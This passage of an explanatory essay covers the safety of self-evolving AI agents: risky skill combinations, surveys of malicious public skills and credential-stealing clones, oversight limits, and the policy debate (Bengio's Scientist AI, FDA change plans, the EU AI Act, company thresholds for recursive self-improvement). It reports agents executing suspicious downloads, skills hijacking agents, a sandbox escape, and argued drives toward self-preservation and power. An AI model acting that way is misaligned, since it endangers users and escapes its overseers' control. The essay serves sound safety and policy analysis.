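but the reverse doesn't hold. A combination can do everything its parts can, so if it is safe, the parts are too. It may also do things that neither part could do alone, and tests of single skills never reach those.

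*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian et al., 2026) examined 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public collection, to find out how common such combinations are. It defined ten dangerous sets of capabilities. For example, an agent that can both read files and send data over the network could leak private files. By this standard, 651 of the skills were safe individually, but the study's software flagged 47,075 of their 211,575 possible pairs (22.25%).

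Most of the flags were probably false alarms, because the software looked for patterns in code and text, and a passing mention could trigger it. Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of the flags were real risks, with a plausible range of 11.3% to 27.4%, after a human reviewer judged 200 flagged cases with help from two language models. The reviewer could see the models' verdicts and upheld them in all 159 cases where the two models agreed, so the reviewer may have deferred to them in some cases.

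A pair of skills that makes harm possible doesn't necessarily make it likely. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download a file and run it, varying only the skills in the prompt. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 with an unrelated pair and 11 with the dangerous pair. The models had no working tools and only wrote replies, so the trials measured their willingness to comply, not what the pair would have let them do.

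In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) ran combined skills in a sandbox and counted only harmful changes to the simulated environment. In one set of tests, a skill that finds things passed its results to a skill that acts on them. Harm was close to zero when the skills ran alone and reached 33.6% when they ran together. In another set, an advisory comment from one skill, such as that a request seemed to be documented, made the agent more likely to treat the request as approved. Risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%.

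The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues' request was obviously suspicious, so whether a model would comply mattered more than its skills. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the danger came from what one skill passed to the next, and a reviewer who reads the two skills' folders separately won't see that.

### Choosing what to test, and when to test again

Software can check every pair of skills against a list of known dangers. Wang and colleagues' checker takes less than a millisecond each time a user installs a skill. In a collection of 50 skills similar to the individually safe ones on ClawHub, it would flag about 270 of the 1,225 pairs for a person to review. That is still a lot to review, and the checker covers only ten patterns.

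Random sampling can estimate how many dangerous pairs there are, but it isn't a good way to find a particular one. If exactly one of the 1,225 pairs is dangerous, testing 100 at random has about an 8% chance of including it. Even if all 100 pass, there could still be a few dozen dangerous pairs, because if there were 35, a sample of that size would miss them all about one time in twenty.

Sampling each kind of danger separately helps ensure that rare kinds are included. Wang and colleagues drew 20 cases from each of their ten patterns. One pattern, which would let an outsider control the computer, made up only 0.07% of the flags, so a purely random sample of 200 would probably have missed it.

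Reviewers should look first where harm would be worst. Xie and colleagues define the risk of a sequence of skills as $r = a \times q$, where $a$ is the probability that the agent uses the sequence and $q$ is the probability that using it causes harm. The formula treats all harm as equal, so a reviewer would also need to multiply by how bad the harm would be. Suppose the robot has a 2% chance this month of reading a medicine label and then opening the bottle, and a 10% chance of causing harm if it does. The risk is 0.2%. A clumsy way of stacking plates might break one every month, but reviewers should still check the medicine sequence first because a child could die.

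Tests also go out of date. Sheth and colleagues argued that one assessment at deployment can't establish the safety of an agent that keeps learning. One review can't establish the safety of a shared skill either, because the skill can change afterwards. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. A reviewer who approved a clone before the change would have seen nothing wrong. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

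Users can protect themselves by staying on the exact version of a skill they approved, as *SoK* recommends. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) describes a lifecycle in which each update goes back into storage, where the system checks the skill's contents and origin.

It makes more sense to test an agent that teaches itself after it has changed by a certain amount than on fixed dates. A robot needs a new test after learning ten skills, but not after a month in which it learned nothing. Going from 50 skills to 60 adds 545 pairs of skills, and a reviewer can start by testing those. If the robot's underlying model has also changed, all 1,770 pairs need testing again, because the model determines how the robot uses its skills.

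A simple calculation shows what the right interval depends on. Suppose a full test costs $c$, each change has probability $p$ of introducing a dangerous skill, and such a skill does damage $d$ for every further change until the next test, which always catches it. With a test after every $n$ changes, the average cost per change is roughly

$$\frac{c}{n} + \frac{p\,d\,n}{2}, \quad\text{which is lowest at}\quad n = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{p\,d}}.$$

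If a test costs \$50, $p$ is 1% and $d$ is \$100, the robot needs a test after every ten changes. If $d$ is four times as high, the robot needs one after every five. In practice nobody knows $p$, and no test catches everything. Irreversible damage also shouldn't be averaged with other damage, so a skill involving medicine should get its own test before its first use. Li describes a similar problem in the routine upkeep of skill collections, where developers set the schedule by rule of thumb, though the best schedule probably depends on a rate of drift they don't observe.

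### Security surveys of public skills

Agents can also get skills from public collections, and in 2026 several groups searched these for security flaws. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covered two marketplaces. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills, the most so far, and reported the results of a smaller survey by the security company Snyk. Li summarises three more surveys. People presumably wrote many of these skills, so the surveys don't show how often the skills agents write themselves are flawed.

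| What the survey counted | Skills examined | Share affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one vulnerability | 31,132 | 26.1% | *Agent Skills in the Wild* |
| A critical security flaw | 3,984 | 13.4% | Snyk, cited by Holzbauer and colleagues |
| A harmful purpose | 98,440 | 4.9% | Li |
| Exposed passwords or keys | 17,022 | 3.1% | Li |
| Malicious behaviour, confirmed by observing it | 98,380 | 0.16% | Li |

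The shares differ partly because the surveys counted different things. A skill with a careless bug is vulnerable but not malicious, and a skill for writing phishing emails may have a harmful purpose even if it has no bugs. The 0.16% amounts to 157 skills, and *SkillProbe* (2026) says the attackers behind such skills fell into two types, those who steal data and those who hijack agents.

But scanners also disagree about the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from one marketplace. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five. Across two marketplaces, individual scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. An owner who relied on one scanner would get results that depended heavily on which scanner they used.

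Many skills that security scanners flag look less suspicious in the context of the software project they belong to. For example, a skill that probes a network for weaknesses is suspicious by itself but normal in a security project. Holzbauer and colleagues used an automatic review to examine 2,887 skills that two scanners had flagged, together with their projects, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The review cost about a cent per skill. Two researchers also inspected 18 of the projects by hand and judged them all harmless.

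The 0.52% is not an estimate of the share of all public skills that are dangerous. The sample left out skills from ClawHub because they don't come with a surrounding project, even though scanners raised the most alarms there. The review also covered at most three code files from each project, and only 100 lines of each, so it could have missed malicious code elsewhere. The review is good evidence that scanners raise too many alarms, but weaker evidence that the rest of the skills are safe.

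*Agent Skills in the Wild* tested its scanner on 200 skills that people had labelled. Of the skills the scanner flagged, 86.7% were vulnerable, and it found 82.5% of all the vulnerable skills. If those rates held for the whole survey, about 1,100 of the roughly 8,100 flagged skills were false alarms, and the scanner missed about 1,500 vulnerable ones. These errors would nearly cancel out in the total, but a user checking a particular skill could still get a wrong result.

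Holzbauer and colleagues also found 121 skills that pointed to seven abandoned projects. A stranger could have claimed the web address of one of these projects and replaced the skill without changing its marketplace listing. The researchers kept the account names reserved to prevent this and told the marketplaces.

### What a review can miss

Agents can change their skills faster than people can read the changes. Li discusses skill collections with 100 to 1,000 edits a day. At five minutes per edit, reviewing a day's edits would take between 8 and 83 hours, so even the low end would fill one reviewer's workday. Zep's software can admit skills without human review, which avoids this workload but means that automatic checks alone determine which skills are admitted.

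Deleting skills that the agent doesn't need would reduce the work of oversight. Li reports that when researchers stopped one system from pruning and merging its skills, the collection grew to 4.5 times the size, while the share of skills in use fell from 71% to 8%. The system also completed 31.1% of tasks, down from 35.6%. The same growth would turn 50 skills into 225, and 1,225 pairs of skills into more than 25,000. But some skills are worth keeping even if they are never used, such as a robot's ability to shut off the gas.

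It is harder to test for an ability that nobody has thought of, such as the island agents' mid-jump throw. The scans that Shao and colleagues proposed for new tools would look mainly for recognisable flaws. Standard safety tests don't solve the problem either. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 of these tests and found that they concentrate more on outside threats, such as malicious instructions, than on problems that arise within the agent. When they ran twelve models on four of the tests, the tests' rankings of the models agreed no better than chance would predict.

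A reviewer could instead look for results that differ sharply from the agent's predictions. The first mid-jump throw went much higher than the agent had predicted, so a rule that sent large prediction errors to a person would have flagged it at once, even though nobody knew to look for it. This works only if the agent makes predictions and records them honestly, and it would miss a skill that developed slowly without any single surprising result.

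Another method is to have a second agent search for dangerous uses of the new skill. The owner could give this agent the jar-opening skill and an hour in a room of household objects to find out what else it can open. If it opens the medicine bottle, the owner learns that the skill can be used to get at medicines. If it fails, the robot may still be able to open the bottle, since a longer search or a different grip might have worked. The owner should therefore also store medicines where they would be safe even if the robot could open the bottle.

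## Whether such agents should be built, and under what rules

A robot that chooses what to learn might teach itself to open medicines, so its owner would have to lock them away. Four groups of researchers have taken different positions on whether such agents should be built. One considers open-ended learning essential to superhuman AI, and another wants safety work to come first. A third opposes fully autonomous agents, and the fourth would build capable systems that aren't agents.

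### The case for open-ended learning

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define a superhuman AI as one that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Such an AI must be able to discover things no human knows. A model trained on a fixed set of data can't do this forever, because an observer would eventually learn everything in the data and stop being surprised by the model's output. The data could in principle be rich enough to teach the skill of discovery itself, but people seldom record how inventions came about, so Hughes and colleagues expect a system to learn this skill sooner by running its own experiments.

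Hughes and colleagues illustrate what is missing with two earlier systems from Google DeepMind, where they work. AlphaGo kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, but it could only play Go. AdA learned to solve tasks in a virtual world with 25 billion possible variations, but its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. Language models cover far more subjects than either, but Hughes and colleagues did not consider the models of 2024 open-ended. They wanted to combine the breadth of language models with the ability of a system like AlphaGo to keep discovering new things.

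The argument also has a gap if it is used to support building self-directed agents. AlphaGo counts as open-ended under Hughes and colleagues' definition, but its designers gave it a single goal, winning, and it never chose another. An AI might therefore make endless discoveries while working on goals that people set. Hughes and colleagues mention agents that set their own goals as one way to generate new experience, but their premises don't show that it is the only way.

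The argument also leaves open whether anyone should build superhuman AI. Hughes and colleagues list several dangers, including people losing the ability to understand or guide what the system creates, and they think a powerful system with those problems isn't worth pursuing. They point out that the system would no longer be open-ended for human observers if its creations became too complex for people to learn from. That is true by definition, but the system would keep running and affecting people who no longer understood it.

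### Safety work before deployment

Sheth and colleagues use the same definition to reach a more cautious conclusion. They argue that one safety assessment can't cover everything an open-ended system will later produce, so safety research has to come before deployment. They cite OpenClaw as a warning. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days while its public skill collection grew to over 5,400 skills. A security audit of the collection found 512 vulnerabilities. Sheth and colleagues want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems, and companies to test their oversight before relying on it.

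It isn't entirely clear how much they want to restrict development. They say the risks must be addressed "before further development", but later write that they don't want development broadly constrained. They would also accept weaker guarantees for art and games than for science or robotics. The milder position is easier to defend, because an agent that invents bad board games does little damage.

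Their rule puts safety work first, but by their own argument nobody can finish that work before release. A workable version would require that, before anyone deploys an agent, its maker can monitor it, stop it and undo what it learns, and that the maker keeps these controls working afterwards.

Sheth and colleagues also consider the objection that limits on such systems may not work, or may be so strict that they destroy the benefits. They answer that studying the risks early can prevent both harm and hasty overregulation. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that the limits will work.

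### Keeping people in control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, which tools to use, and whether to continue. At the highest level, it creates and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products and research against 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and truthfulness, and concluded that the risks to people grow as people give up more control. They are most worried about safety, because safety failures can kill people.

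They support this with an incident from 1980, when computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and recognised the false alarm. The incident is a strong reason to have a person check a warning before missiles are launched, but a weaker reason to have a person check a robot's actions before it handles a jar.

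Mitchell and colleagues don't measure how often agents cause harm at each level of autonomy, or compare agents with the people they would replace. A self-driving car takes control away from its driver, but if the driver is drunk, that may make everyone safer. They also report "no clear benefit" of full autonomy, although their review lists benefits that could grow with autonomy, such as more help for users and new ideas for solving environmental problems.

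"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines full autonomy in two ways, so it is unclear what the paper would prohibit. Its text describes a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", while its table of levels requires only that the agent create and run new code. Voyager and ordinary coding assistants are already fully autonomous by the table's definition, even in a sandbox. They don't meet the text's definition as long as they can't escape the sandbox. The text's narrower definition makes more sense, and it turns the ban into a requirement for constraints that an agent can't get past. ROME's sandbox did not meet that requirement.

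The levels also don't indicate whether an agent chooses its own goals or how much damage it can do. An agent with access to a bank account, one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, could empty the account without writing any code. A robot that sets its own goals in a room full of spare jars has more freedom but can do much less harm.

### Capable systems that are not agents

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger comes from combining superhuman ability with agency, the capacity to change the world in pursuit of goals. Nobody knows how to specify an agent's goals so that it will avoid unwanted behaviour, and almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself and gain power. The chance of a catastrophe is unknown, but the harm could be extreme. They believe this calls for the precautionary principle, which means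 evaluating such a risk carefully before taking it.

Their alternative is "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain what it has observed, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer or event is. It might estimate a 4% chance that a child will get hurt if the kitchen robot opens the cupboard, but it would have no preference about whether the robot does. Because a forecast can influence what it predicts, as an election forecast can affect how people vote, the system could make its predictions for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist.

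If people build agents anyway, Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would allow an action only if

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, \text{situation}) \leq \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the risk people are willing to accept. This limit needs care when an agent acts often. Suppose $\epsilon$ is one in a million and the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, each with exactly that risk and independent of the others. The chance that it causes harm within a year is about 31%. People would have to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each action.

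A harder problem is that a short program could turn a predictor into an agent, as a harness does with a language model. The program could query Scientist AI for the movement most likely to open the cupboard, have a robot make that movement, feed back the result and repeat. Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards against agency arising inside their system, but somebody else can add it from outside. Their proposal therefore depends on people choosing not to do this, or on rules that stop them.

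If open-ended discovery would help humanity manage the risks of superhuman AI, as Hughes and colleagues expect, then doing without it would also be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues would reply that Scientist AI could suggest theories and experiments for human researchers to pursue. Scientist AI was only a research plan in 2025, so nobody could compare its discoveries with those of an agent.

None of these positions rules out every agent that learns. Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous agents, and Bengio and colleagues offer their guardrail in case society decides to go ahead with building agents. Anyone who permits agents that learn needs rules for a product that may change within a month.

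### Change plans for medical devices

Regulators have faced this problem with medical software. Suppose a company sells a program in the US that looks for strokes on brain scans. Normally the company would have to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review any significant change, even an improvement. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the company to submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without applying again.

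The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- A description of each planned change.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The maker of the stroke program might plan to retrain it on images from two new brands of scanner. It could promise to test the new version on 2,000 scans that it hadn't used in training, and to replace the old version only if the new one finds at least 95% of the strokes. The plan can include changes that software makes automatically, but the program must keep its intended use, so it couldn't start looking for tumours. The FDA also wants the changes to be few and specific enough to check.

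A robot's maker could write a similar plan, saying that the robot will learn to open more kinds of food jar and that the maker will test it on fifty unfamiliar lids and on twenty containers it must not open. Tests this small are not very reassuring. A robot with a 14% chance of opening each forbidden container would still open none of them in about 5% of such tests.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for systems it classes as high-risk. The provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and must do so again after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The FDA reads a medical device's plan before the product goes on sale, whereas the EU lets many providers assess their own systems without requiring an outsider to approve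 the plan.

The Act also requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it safely. Under a separate provision, providers of systems that continue to learn must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The customer-service agent that learned from the ratings of its own refunds had this kind of feedback loop.

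That agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, though, and a kitchen robot might too. The rules cover listed uses such as hiring, credit and education, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Data-protection law already applies, but it protects information about people and doesn't limit what a machine may learn to do.

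### Skills that are missing from the plan

A change plan lists changes rather than skills, and one change can produce several skills. Suppose a robot learns to open food jars, as its maker planned, and passes every test. The same grip also opens medicine bottles, which nobody included in the tests. The maker has followed the plan, so the plan doesn't require another review, even though the robot now has a skill that no one has assessed.

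The EU AI Act's definition of a substantial modification has a similar weakness. It covers an unplanned change only if the change affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A new skill such as opening medicine bottles might well affect safety, but a provider that hasn't noticed the skill won't know that the system needs a new assessment.

A broader plan doesn't help. "The robot will learn whatever is useful in a kitchen" would cover the medicine bottle, but nobody could test a robot against it. It would be better to leave the skills open and set firm limits on what the robot can affect. A cap on the force of its gripper, for example, applies to every skill, including those nobody foresaw.

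The plan could also require the robot to stop using any technique that gives a surprising result until a person has examined it. This rule would have delayed the harmless mid-jump throw on the island, and it wouldn't help with a skill that developed without a surprise. So people can plan in advance how to handle an unforeseen skill once somebody notices it, but until then they have to rely on the limits.

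### Company thresholds for AI that builds AI

The leading AI companies have written their own rules for a more drastic change, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor entirely on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this recursive self-improvement. An agent that edits its notes is far from doing this, but one that becomes good enough at AI research could do it. The companies set thresholds for this ability and decide in advance what they will do when a system reaches them.

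| Framework | What the company looks for | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 ("High") | AI that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 ("Critical") | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
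| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | AI that has substantially sped up AI progress, or that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI at a similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety review before release and before large-scale internal use |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | AI that can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher, or a year of progress equal to two average years from 2018 to 2024 | Stronger security, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own |

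Some of these thresholds concern what a model can do, and others concern how fast a company or the whole field is moving. Speed is harder to fake but takes longer to confirm. Under OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, a new generation of models might take only four weeks, and that pace must last "several months". If that means three months, the company could produce about three generations before confirming that it had crossed the threshold. This is presumably why OpenAI also watches for a superhuman AI researcher.

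It can also be unclear how close a company is to its threshold. Anthropic's 2025 threshold is two years of progress in one, measured against the pace from 2018 to 2024. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But METR's figure apparently compares progress with and without AI's help. Anthropic could therefore be well below the threshold if progress without AI's help is now slower than it was from 2018 to 2024, or above it if that progress is now faster.

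The companies judge for themselves whether they have reached a threshold, and they can change what happens when they do. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its earlier promise to hold back, whatever its competitors did, whenever its safeguards fell short. It put more weight on regular public risk reports and measures it would like the whole industry to adopt.

These thresholds also work poorly for self-evolving agents if a company tests only the model it is about to release. OpenSkill's agents improved by writing skills for themselves, with no change to their weights, so a model could test below a threshold and cross it later using its own notes and tools. Companies would need to test the model together with the skills, notes and tools it has accumulated, and repeat the test as it adds more.

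### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to put some of these rules into law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that it is possible to build AI safely. But he wants companies to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised the five rules that he proposes for companies at or near the frontier:

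1. A company assesses the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and discloses serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed third parties test the models and can block both release and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
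5. A company may not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Several of these measures apply during training and internal use, so they are better suited than a single pre-release test to systems that keep changing. Evaluators working inside a company could also notice when a system changes between tests.

The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, as The Straits Times reported. During that time, the company can still use the new model for safety and security work. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

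In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, where the only sensible thing is to stop, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add 12 to 18 months.

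Even these totals overstate the delay, because the company can keep using its older model in the meantime. Suppose the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. During a wait of $w$ days, the company does the equivalent of $1.5w$ days of unaided research instead of $2w$. The new model can make up the difference in

$$\frac{2w - 1.5w}{2} = 0.25w$$

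days. A 14-day wait therefore costs three and a half days, and a 90-day wait about three weeks. The delay grows with the gap between the models. If the new one made research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would cost about 76 days. So the rule does least when progress is gradual and most when a model is suddenly much better, which is when people most need time to examine it.

A waiting period also needs a clear starting point. A company knows when it has finished training a new model, but an agent that edits its memory and tools every night never reaches such a point. It could improve a lot through small changes, none of which would make it "significantly more capable" overnight. For such agents, the wait would have to start after a certain amount of improvement since the last review. A household robot that teaches itself to open locks would be exempt from the wait, because its maker is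 unlikely to be near the frontier.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on the same day (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the plan from Anthropic's Dario Amodei "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks had argued in September that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should keep AI companies in line (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also described the fear of AI as "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

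The charge has some merit. If every company has to wait, the leader keeps its lead. A startup that caught up would need licensed testers, resident evaluators and spare time, all of which an established company can provide more easily. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doesn't share Sacks's dislike of regulation. He thinks the race is dangerous and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

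Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-interest. The rules would apply to Anthropic immediately, but to startups only if they caught up. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. A company trying to protect itself would normally prefer one weak national rule. Amodei also argues that companies that follow the rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

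Relying on liability alone, as Sacks prefers, works reasonably well for small harms, such as a robot breaking plates, because the owner can show what the robot did and the maker can pay. It works less well when the harm costs more than the company is worth, because the company can't pay for all of it and so has too little reason to prevent it. Liability also takes effect only after the damage is done. If the agent has been rewriting its own notes for months, the injured person may struggle to prove whose carelessness caused the harm.

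Whether the plan amounts to regulatory capture depends more on who would run it than on Amodei's motives. If the companies choose and pay their own testers, the testers have a reason to be lenient. Congress could reduce that risk by having a public agency assign the testers, funding them through a fee on every frontier company, and publishing what they find.
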